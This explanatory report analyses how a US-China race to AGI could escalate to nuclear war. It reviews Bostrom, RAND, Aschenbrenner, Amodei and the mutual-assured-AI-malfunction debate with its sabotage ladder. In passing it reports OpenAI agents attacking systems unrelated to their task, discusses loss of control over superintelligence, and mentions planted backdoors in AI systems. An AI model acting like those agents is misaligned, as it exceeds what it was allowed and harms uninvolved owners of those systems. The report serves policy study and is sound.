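# Analyses and Scenarios of Nuclear War Risk in a Race to AGI

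## The question and the terms it needs

Analyses of nuclear war risk in a race to AGI study a scenario in which two nuclear-armed states compete to build very advanced artificial intelligence, one appears to be pulling far ahead, and the other acts to stop it or to protect itself. The conflict then escalates until someone uses nuclear weapons. Most authors have the United States and China in mind. Think tanks, AI researchers and forecasters have written about this in earnest since 2023. No such conflict has ever happened, so they rely on historical analogy, formal models, war games and argument.

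AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require performance at the level of the most competent humans. The Washington Times (2025) reported that researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, use the term for a theoretical system that outperforms human abilities. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues report his objection and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

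The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters to a rival state. AGI would give a state a vast supply of expert labour. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his Senate testimony for RAND, Jim Mitre (2025) imagined a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A defence ministry would find that alarming but could picture it, whereas superintelligence might produce weapons that nobody has thought of. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI, could lead from AGI to superintelligence. If such an explosion is likely, a rival that sees another state reaching AGI has reason to fear that superintelligence will follow within months.

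A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones. Being richer or cleverer than a nuclear power is not enough if that power has a secure second strike, meaning it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy much of the attacker's country. The stronger state would also need a way around the arsenal, such as a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively. According to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), accurate missiles long ago made fixed silos vulnerable, so the United States, Russia and China put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Those forces survive because an enemy cannot find them all at once.

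This report also distinguishes preventive attacks from preemptive ones. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) recalls that while the United States alone had the atomic bomb, Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from building one, though no strike took place. A preemptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, as when a government sees a rival loading bombers for a raid the next morning and bombs the airfields overnight. The rival in that example could calm its neighbour by unloading the bombers, but it would have no equally simple way to do so if the neighbour feared its growing strength.

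### Four routes from an AI race to nuclear use

People who argue about the risk of nuclear war over AI may mean different kinds of war. At least four are worth distinguishing.

In the first, the trailing state attacks the AI project itself. It might begin with hacking or sabotage, then fire missiles at data centres if those fail. The leading state hits back at whatever launched the attack, and each reply gives the other side grounds for a larger one. Bostrom warned that a "surgical strike" on a rival's project might set off a wider confrontation, and might not be feasible if the host country had taken precautions. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible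 intelligence explosion on the other side would make a state much more likely to accept a similar risk.

The second route starts when the trailing state's leaders come to believe that the rival's AI will soon find their submarines and launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. It needs no attack on any AI project. The leaders may fire while they still can, which strategists call "use it or lose it". Or they may loosen control over their weapons to make retaliation more certain, for example by planning to launch as soon as an attack seems to be under way instead of riding it out, or by handing launch authority down the chain of command. The Soviet Union did something like the latter late in the Cold War. Geist and Lohn describe Perimetr, a system that would pass authority to field commanders automatically but always kept a human in the loop. Such measures make accidents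 more dangerous. In 1983 Soviet early warning malfunctioned and reported an American attack that did not exist, and a force under looser control would have had less time to discover the error.

In the third route, the leading state moves first, by coercion. It has, or seems to have, the means to cripple its rival, and it demands something such as an end to the rival's AI programme or a concession over disputed territory. Geist and Lohn thought that precise conventional weapons able to reach silos and launchers would make such demands far more believable than any nuclear threat would. The rival might give in, or it might put its nuclear forces on alert and let the danger rise, betting that the richer and safer state will back down. Geist and Lohn list three ways such a confrontation could end in nuclear war: the threatened state fires before it loses its weapons, it retaliates after a failed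 disarming strike, or the crisis leads to an accident. The leading state could do a good deal to prevent this by showing restraint, but restraint does less to reassure a rival that fears what the leader might do later.

The fourth begins with a dispute unrelated to AI, above all the one over Taiwan, which China claims. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait leads to war. One reason they give is that nobody can count AI capability the way they can count planes and missiles, so both sides may enter a confrontation believing they would win. AI in weapons and command systems would also leave less time for decisions. After such a war, it would be hard to say how much the race was to blame.

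The routes can overlap. For example, officers who see a missile heading for a data centre may think it is the start of a disarming strike.

### Where the question came from

The central concept, decisive strategic advantage, comes from Bostrom's book. He defined it as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". In his account, whether any project gets that far ahead depends mostly on the speed of the final stage of AI development.

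His model is simple. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

dI/dt = (effort) / (difficulty)

Suppose that outside effort is a constant *c* and that difficulty equals 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's capability. Growth is then dI/dt = cI, which is exponential, and Bostrom sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. If the system also contributes to its own improvement, total effort becomes *c* + *I*, and growth becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. From the crossover point, where the system contributes as much as everyone else together, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, though physical limits would intervene before then.

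Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. If difficulty stays constant and the system does all the work, the result is plain exponential growth. He concedes that the real curve is not well characterised. The model does show how a modest lead could become a huge one. He found that the gap between the superpowers in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, ranged from about one month to 60 months. A project might have a six-month lead on a path from human level to strong superintelligence that takes a year, with the crossover after nine months. It would then finish while its rival, six months along the same path, was still three months short of the crossover.

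A lead in machine intelligence does not by itself give a state a way to deal with its rivals' nuclear submarines. Bostrom's nearest historical analogy is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when he says the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage. Even that is open to doubt. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, one commenter took the early bomb as the standard example of a world-dominating weapon. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Alternative history proves little either way, but the reply is a fair reason not to assume that a technological monopoly brings dominance. Bostrom thought that conquering the world by nuclear war would have done almost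 unthinkable harm even then. He wrote that the calculation would change for a state so far ahead that it could disarm everyone else at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

He wrote only a few sentences on war between racing states, but they anticipate much of the later debate. A laggard facing total defeat might launch a desperate preventive strike, and a frontrunner who expects this might strike first, which would be preemptive. He also noted that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire, especially if the host lacked an effective deterrent. He was unsure that governments would see an intelligence explosion coming, and did not rule out that their intelligence agencies would miss it entirely. He expected most of the harm from a race to come from developers cutting back on safety rather than from war.

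Geist and Lohn started instead with nuclear weapons and the AI that was then foreseeable. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops, each with 15 to 19 participants from AI research, nuclear security and government, and asked how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The participants disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's launchers. In one session, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, thought the state being tracked would always be able to fool its enemy's algorithms.

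Geist and Lohn themselves argued that the fear could do damage before anyone settled the technical question. A tracking system need only appear capable to make an enemy doubt its ability to retaliate, and one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. They illustrated the technical side with a RAND model of the hunt for mobile launchers. A launcher can drive away while the missile is in the air, so the attacker has to cover the whole area the launcher might have reached. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, covering that area requires three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones per launcher, even if the attacker knew exactly where the launcher was at the moment of firing. One or two cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same. A serious disarming force would therefore have to be near its targets, where the other side would probably see it and panic.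 Geist and Lohn also drew a hopeful conclusion from this, that states could agree to keep such weapons at a distance.

### How the question changed

That analysis says little about superintelligence. Geist and Lohn judged that both superintelligence and the opposite case, stalled progress, had "only limited relevance" for nuclear war. They reasoned that a superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, making nuclear strategy irrelevant in either case. This may be right about the world after superintelligence arrives, but it leaves out the months or years before, when nobody has superintelligence yet, one state seems close, and its rival still has all its nuclear weapons.

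The later work is about that interval. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on the race itself as a source of instability. The feared event is now a rival's approach to AGI, whatever effect AGI might have on nuclear launchers.

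This changes the trailing state's problem. It can counter a better tracking system with decoys or more missiles, but it does not know what to buy against a research programme whose products nobody can specify, so the obvious target is the programme itself. If it waits for proof, it may be too late to act, which is the ordinary logic of preventive war. Promises from the leader offer limited reassurance, because a state can promise not to use its future power, but nobody may be able to hold it to that promise once it has the power. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. Bostrom describes a similar case from Reykjavík in 1986, when Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union and Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

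However, Rendall and colleagues think leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, unlike a tracking system that can be tested or a missile regiment that can be photographed. Leaders who dismiss it would not start a war over it, but they might also build it carelessly.

Writers who take the danger seriously have split into four camps. Some want the United States and its allies to win first, by a margin that leaves rivals no good option. Others want states to deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A third camp, much of whose work comes from RAND, recommends restraint and resilience against attack. A fourth holds that racing invites attack and that states should not race. The scenario AI 2027 depicts the same pressures month by month, while Chinese strategists tend to focus on whether their own country's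 nuclear forces would survive. The camps disagree about whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, whether the trailing state would notice in time, how much risk its leaders would accept, and which attacks would lead to nuclear use. On the last question, the closest thing to evidence comes from game theory and tabletop exercises.

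## Strategies for a decisive democratic lead and what they say about nuclear-armed rivals

Most people who want the United States to win the race believe that somebody will build superintelligence fairly soon, that a dictatorship that got there first could make its rule permanent, and that a close race would be more dangerous than a lopsided one. Most do not want a war with China. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a US lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He is one of the few advocates to explain what would happen to the rival's nuclear weapons.

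### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner thought Americans underrated China. In 2024 Chinese firms could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that their performance per dollar was only two to three times worse than that of an equivalent Nvidia chip. Over the previous decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He argued that China could steal whatever else it needed because American labs guarded their secrets badly. If it stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an automated AI researcher, it could begin its own intelligence explosion, and might move through it faster by being less careful.

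He thought a Chinese victory might be irreversible, because an army and police force of obedient robots would remove the threat of coups and uprisings that dictators have always had to fear. He also worried about a narrow American win. A government with a two-month lead would not have time to stop and check whether it still controlled its own systems, while one with a two-year lead could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

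Aschenbrenner doubts that any treaty with China to slow AI development together would last. If a lead of a few months is decisive, each side would have a strong incentive to cheat. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither would have gained much by cheating and starting a crash programme.

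The argument applies to nuclear war as well as AI safety, and it has some merit. Two evenly matched states, each fielding new weapons every few months, would cause each other repeated scares about whether their deterrents still worked. A state far ahead might cause its rival only one such scare, though a severe one.

Aschenbrenner expects a decisive democratic lead to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. He thinks better sensors would find mobile launchers and even the quietest of today's submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border, sabotage the weapons and attack the chain of command. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. His historical examples do not settle whether any of this is technically feasible. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more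 than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and an army can absorb the loss of 31 tanks. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. At that rate three missiles would still get through, and with nuclear warheads they could destroy three cities.

Aschenbrenner gives no single figure for how long the dangerous period would last. It would begin when the rival's leaders conclude that they are losing, and end when the United States can disarm them or they accept terms. It might last months if superhuman hacking alone could shut down an older military, but it could last years if the United States first had to build enormous numbers of drones and interceptors. He writes in a footnote that states will have a big incentive to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before the owner turns them into a lasting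 physical advantage. He also sees a real chance that the race will end during a world war.

Aschenbrenner wants to spend part of the lead on safety, but he does not consider that a six-month delay to check the systems would also give a rival with working nuclear weapons six more months to decide whether to attack. The delay may still be worth it, since losing control of a superintelligence could be worse. The data centres would need protection in the meantime, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's critical look back at the essay series, reports that Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence to provide it. If so, his plan to make China's deterrent useless would depend for a time on America's own deterrent.

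### Amodei's coalition and the Commission's programme

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version of the strategy that he calls an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and gain a clear lead in AI, even if only temporarily. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries decided that they too were better off accepting the bargain than competing.

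Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) restated the plan and gave more detail on how the coalition would work. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Amodei imagines a data centre equivalent to 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He suggests that a nation even three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

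Unlike swordsmen, China and Russia have nuclear missiles. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons as something that resets all of geopolitics, but he does not discuss these existing arsenals. He does not say whether the coalition should be able to destroy them, or how long the rivals would stay dangerous while it pulled ahead. This leaves open two very different strategies. A coalition that could win any conventional war but left the arsenals alone would alarm Beijing, but perhaps be tolerable. If it could also disarm China, the Chinese leadership would face the choice that Aschenbrenner describes.

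The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had the same ambition. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, was a Manhattan Project for AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their supplies a "DX" rating, which marks orders as top priority in American defence procurement. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most authors call superintelligence.

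Their recommendation doesn't cover China's nuclear forces or what China might be offered for losing. This is odd because, a few pages earlier, they noted that China had just carried out its first intercontinental missile test into the South Pacific in more than 40 years. They also thought it unlikely that anyone could dissuade Xi Jinping if he decided on actions that risked a catastrophic conflict. If that is right, they need to explain how he would respond to a crash programme to leave China behind.

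### The Lawfare objection

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the advocates focus on the wrong question. Goldstein and Salib ask whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, and argue that neither answer supports the usual case for racing.

If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race does not rule the world. It can win proxy wars and conventional conflicts far from the loser's territory. The loser's nuclear weapons would not prevent these, just as America's did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A United States that lost the race could no longer police the globe, but it could still deter an invasion. The same should hold for China, though Goldstein and Salib do not emphasize this. If Beijing expects its deterrent to survive, an American victory would threaten only its influence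 and perhaps its hopes for Taiwan, so it has much less reason to risk nuclear war.

Goldstein and Salib are unsure that deterrence would fail, since nuclear weapons use old, simple technology, are not networked, and in some cases sit in submarines under hundreds of feet of noisy sea. They are mainly concerned that governments expecting it to fail would take steps that made an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A state worried about drones killing its president could delegate launch authority down the chain of command, as the Soviet Union planned to do through Perimetr. It could go further and build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. It could even hide a stockpile at home and threaten to detonate all of it, hoping that fear of a nuclear winter would deter everyone. Missile defence would be useless against that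 threat because the weapons would be detonated where they were stored.

Aschenbrenner could reply, based on the essay he published nine months earlier, that the leader would move too fast for the rival to adapt, and that even a dangerous transition is better if a democracy wins. The second point is fair, because Goldstein and Salib show that both outcomes are dangerous but not that they are equally bad. The point about speed is weaker. Building a dead hand takes time, but a government can delegate launch authority with an order, and it could do so out of fear long before anyone has built a billion drones.

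### What a losing rival would have to believe

Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return they would accept safety rules and a ban on proliferation. He wants the deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects, and expects rivals to accept because they would have no other option.

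His precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation. But the United States was asking countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft the resulting treaty, kept its arsenal. The new offer would go to nuclear powers whose arsenals were about to stop protecting them.

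To accept the offer, a leader in Beijing would have to believe that the race was over, and Aschenbrenner himself gives him grounds for doubt, since China might catch up again by stealing model weights. If the leader thinks he still can catch up, he keeps racing. The offer would reach him at about the point when he thinks he has almost lost, and his motive to attack the American clusters would be strongest then, because every month of waiting makes him weaker.

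He would also have to believe that he had no better option. But while his missiles work, he can put them on alert and demand better terms or an end to the American project. Once they no longer work, Washington no longer needs his agreement. The deal therefore has to be made while he still has a usable arsenal, and he has to choose not to bargain with it.

The promise of noninterference also poses a severe commitment problem, because it would have to outlast the president who guaranteed it, at a time when China had lost its main means of punishing a breach. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and puts his hope in the wisdom of the American founders. A Chinese leader is unlikely to share that hope. He might agree with Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, which attacked Amodei for wanting to arm a military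 whose president had "just invaded one sovereign country". Noninterference would also be hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's plan to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, since somebody would have to make sure that no Chinese data centre was training a forbidden system.

Even a sincere promise would mean little if the United States lost control of its AI, so to accept the offer, China would have to trust American engineering as well as American intentions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. He also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

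Amodei's terms are harder for Beijing to accept. Members of his coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. He says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and that the coalition should gradually admit countries less like its founders. But he also says the coalition should contain and outcompete regimes that remain committed to repression. The Chinese Communist Party could reasonably take this as a demand that it give up some of the tools it uses to rule.

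Russia would see the offer differently, since it has no AI programme near the frontier to trade away. Its nuclear arsenal makes it a great power, and American superintelligence might make that arsenal worthless. A share of new medicines and faster growth would be poor compensation, so Russia would still have reason to panic even if the deal satisfied China.

Aschenbrenner's account of arms control in the 1980s suggests how the leading state could make a better offer. By his reasoning, that arms control was stable because each side kept enough weapons to make cheating pointless. If China kept a secure second strike, it could accept being poorer and weaker than the United States, because it could still inflict great damage if the United States broke its promises. Washington would have to forgo the ability to disarm China, and do so early and in a way that China could verify. This would sacrifice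 part of the dominance that Aschenbrenner wants the lead to bring. The coalition would still keep most of the economic and conventional military advantages that Amodei describes, so the concession could weaken Amodei's strategy less than Aschenbrenner's.

### Amodei's change of emphasis and American policy in 2026

Some critics reject the whole strategy. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it goes against America's security interests, and others argue that racing itself invites attack. Amodei has not rejected the strategy, but in 2026 he changed his mind about speed.

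In January Amodei was still writing mainly out of fear of losing to a dictatorship, though he ranked AI companies as the next danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States. By September he wanted the frontier to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, largely because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

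According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and backed chip controls and stronger protection against model theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and he wants the United States to work with China on safety while maintaining export controls.

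This is an improvement for a nuclear-armed rival, if the rival can believe the offer. A speed limit would make a sudden leap to superintelligence less likely, and talks would begin before anyone had won. But Amodei is asking China to cooperate with a country that would keep withholding chips to stay ahead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which dismissed the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Beijing would also need a reason to trust evaluators whom American companies had let into their offices.

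The American government has changed its position less than Amodei has. Early in 2025, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China, alongside a light touch on regulation. In September 2026, President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). His administration has nonetheless set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The hotline could help if Chinese officers mistook a runaway AI agent for an American attack, but it would do little to reassure them about what the United States would do with a decisive lead.

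## Mutual assured AI malfunction: deterrence by sabotage

A rival that distrusts American promises could try to stop the United States from getting a decisive lead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and Alexandr Wang (of the data company Scale AI) built a strategy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect powerful states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that might let its owner dominate them, and they think governments could turn those threats into a fairly stable form of deterrence. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a secure second strike.

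Others had already proposed using force against AI projects. In his critique *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first, with force to uphold it, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the threat of force and hope that agreements will follow. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that launched the paper, Hendrycks (2025) wrote that voluntary pauses by companies could not change the fact that governments see AI as a means to military dominance.

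### Why a rival would attack the project

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) share Aschenbrenner's view that this could give one state the means to undermine nuclear deterrence. They think no rival would trust that state's promises not to use them. The state might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would give even its allies reason for alarm.

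The gap between the two countries' AI capabilities should alarm a rival, whatever their absolute level. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the gap will become large. When they wrote, they put China only about six months behind and thought it could very likely steal American models if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could matter a great deal during a recursion. Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion supports them, but only if AI research speeds up as sharply as he assumed. Wildeford and Delaney also expect nuclear powers to harden their arsenals well enough to keep the ability to launch a second strike. They may be right, but sabotage would require only that a government feared losing that ability.

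### The escalation ladder

The proposed response starts small, with spying to learn what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, so spies should be able to learn a good deal. They might also steal a model's weights. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals.

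Covert sabotage comes next. An intruder could degrade a training run so that it produced a worse model, and the developers might blame their own mistakes. Delaney's December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could also plant backdoors in American systems, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the armed forces afraid to use those systems. Other methods he mentions include hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up data centres, and frequently assassinating leading researchers.

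If covert methods fail, the state moves to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think these buildings are good targets because they are enormous and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. The supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile too, and a powerful state could block them for months or years.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put "broader hostilities", meaning threats to things other than AI, at the top of their escalation ladder. They leave open how far these would go. They mention nuclear weapons mainly as a comparison, writing that under MAIM, as under MAD, "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". Delaney's ladder, which combines theirs with his own ideas, continues to tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and then to nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic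 pulse would wreck power grids and electronics across the country and set AI back by years. He thinks each rung is much less likely than the ones below it.

The step from hacking to missiles may be harder for China than the ladder suggests. Delaney points out in a note that China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. An American president would see intercontinental missiles coming and have to judge what they carried before they landed. A supposedly limited strike on a data centre is therefore close to nuclear war for China, which may have no usable option between sabotage and such a strike.

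Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on measures that would keep the conflict low on the escalation ladder. States would tell each other which AI projects they considered intolerable and discuss these limits as the technology changed. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They would also develop ways to verify what others were doing, such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Delaney adds that builders could put data centres in remote places, away from military bases and vital civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

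### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to punish, which can deter even if retaliation would come too late to save anyone. MAIM instead relies on a threat to stop the project before it is finished, so the saboteur acts first and succeeds if the project fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. In standard strategic terms it is closer to prevention, since a training run may be months away from producing anything its owner could use in an attack. This makes the threat less believable than a threat to retaliate, because a government that bombs a data centre in peacetime starts a war it could have put off, while one that has just lost several cities has little left to lose.

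Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) work and argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks or may lack all of them. Under MAD, an attack that triggers nuclear retaliation is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who sent it. The victim's weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand how MAD works.

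Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is being judged by the standards of the wrong kind of deterrence, and they are partly right. A saboteur does not need to identify an attacker, or to have forces that can survive a first strike by AI, since it does not wait for one. But it must still recognise a dangerous project and be reasonably sure of crippling it, so several of the seven conditions still matter.

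Their answer on attribution also weakens another part of their argument. They say sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it, and that early acts of sabotage would signal that the rival had crossed a line. But an anonymous attack is a poor signal. If Moscow sabotages a training run in Texas and Washington suspects Beijing, Washington may put pressure on the wrong government, and Beijing may mistake that pressure for the start of an American campaign.

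### Whether sabotage would be enough

According to Abecassis, deterrence requires a line that a state must cross to reach a forbidden goal, and the other side must be able to monitor and communicate that line. The other side must be credibly able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh the value of the goal to the target. The target must also weigh harms against benefits. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting almost all of these conditions, but his case is strongest on whether states are able to carry out the threat.

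Abecassis expects sabotage to delay an AI project without ending it. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. AI hardware may be spread over many sites run by different organisations, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis had also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and he had yet to see sabotage, or even missile strikes, stop development.

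Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published eight days after the paper. They say, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses essentially as much by halting its programme as by suffering a successful attack on it. Since the state loses the programme either way, it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

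A little algebra shows how these objections fit together. Let V be what a state gains by winning the race, compared with holding back, and let L be what it loses if it races and its rival stops it, again compared with holding back. If sabotage works with probability s, racing is worth (1 − s)V − sL. Deterrence therefore requires

s > V / (V + L)

If V is 100 and L is 10, sabotage must succeed more than about 91 percent of the time to deter. If L rises to 100, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The RAND objection amounts to the claim that L is close to zero, in which case only sabotage that is nearly certain to succeed will deter anyone.

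Some critics have made a similar argument by treating the prize as infinite, so that racing always beats restraint and MAIM has no stable equilibrium. That conclusion follows from the assumption, because any chance of winning an infinite prize justifies any risk. By the same reasoning, a large enough prize would have defeated nuclear deterrence too. The claim about equilibrium is also too strong, since every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The critics can fairly say that the likely equilibrium is a bad one, in which both states race and both sabotage, which is what Abecassis saw in his exercises.

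With a finite prize, a state can make its threat work by raising either s or L. If it cannot improve its sabotage, it has to raise L by threatening something besides the AI project, such as the power grid or a naval base. Abecassis describes this as a slide from denial to punishment, and he considers punishment more likely to escalate. Relying on punishment would bring MAIM back to the kind of threat that Hendrycks and Khoja say it does not need.

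Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer the RAND objection by tying the threat of sabotage to especially dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion. A state that gave up recursion could keep its data centres and continue developing AI more slowly, so it would have much to lose by provoking an attack. They add that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The first benefit is fairly convincing, but the second also carries a risk, since a rival that learns the leader will not stop may conclude that it has to fight.

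### The nuclear threat against the saboteur

Threats of retaliation can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that possibility before crippling a major American AI project, and even more before firing missiles at one. Its leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence. A government determined to win the race could exploit this by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage while it hardened and hid its projects.

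Hendrycks and Khoja do not really answer this. They use the same nuclear threat to argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. That is a decent argument for ambiguity, but if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it could also protect the data centres connected to the grid. The commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible, though destabilising, way around MAIM.

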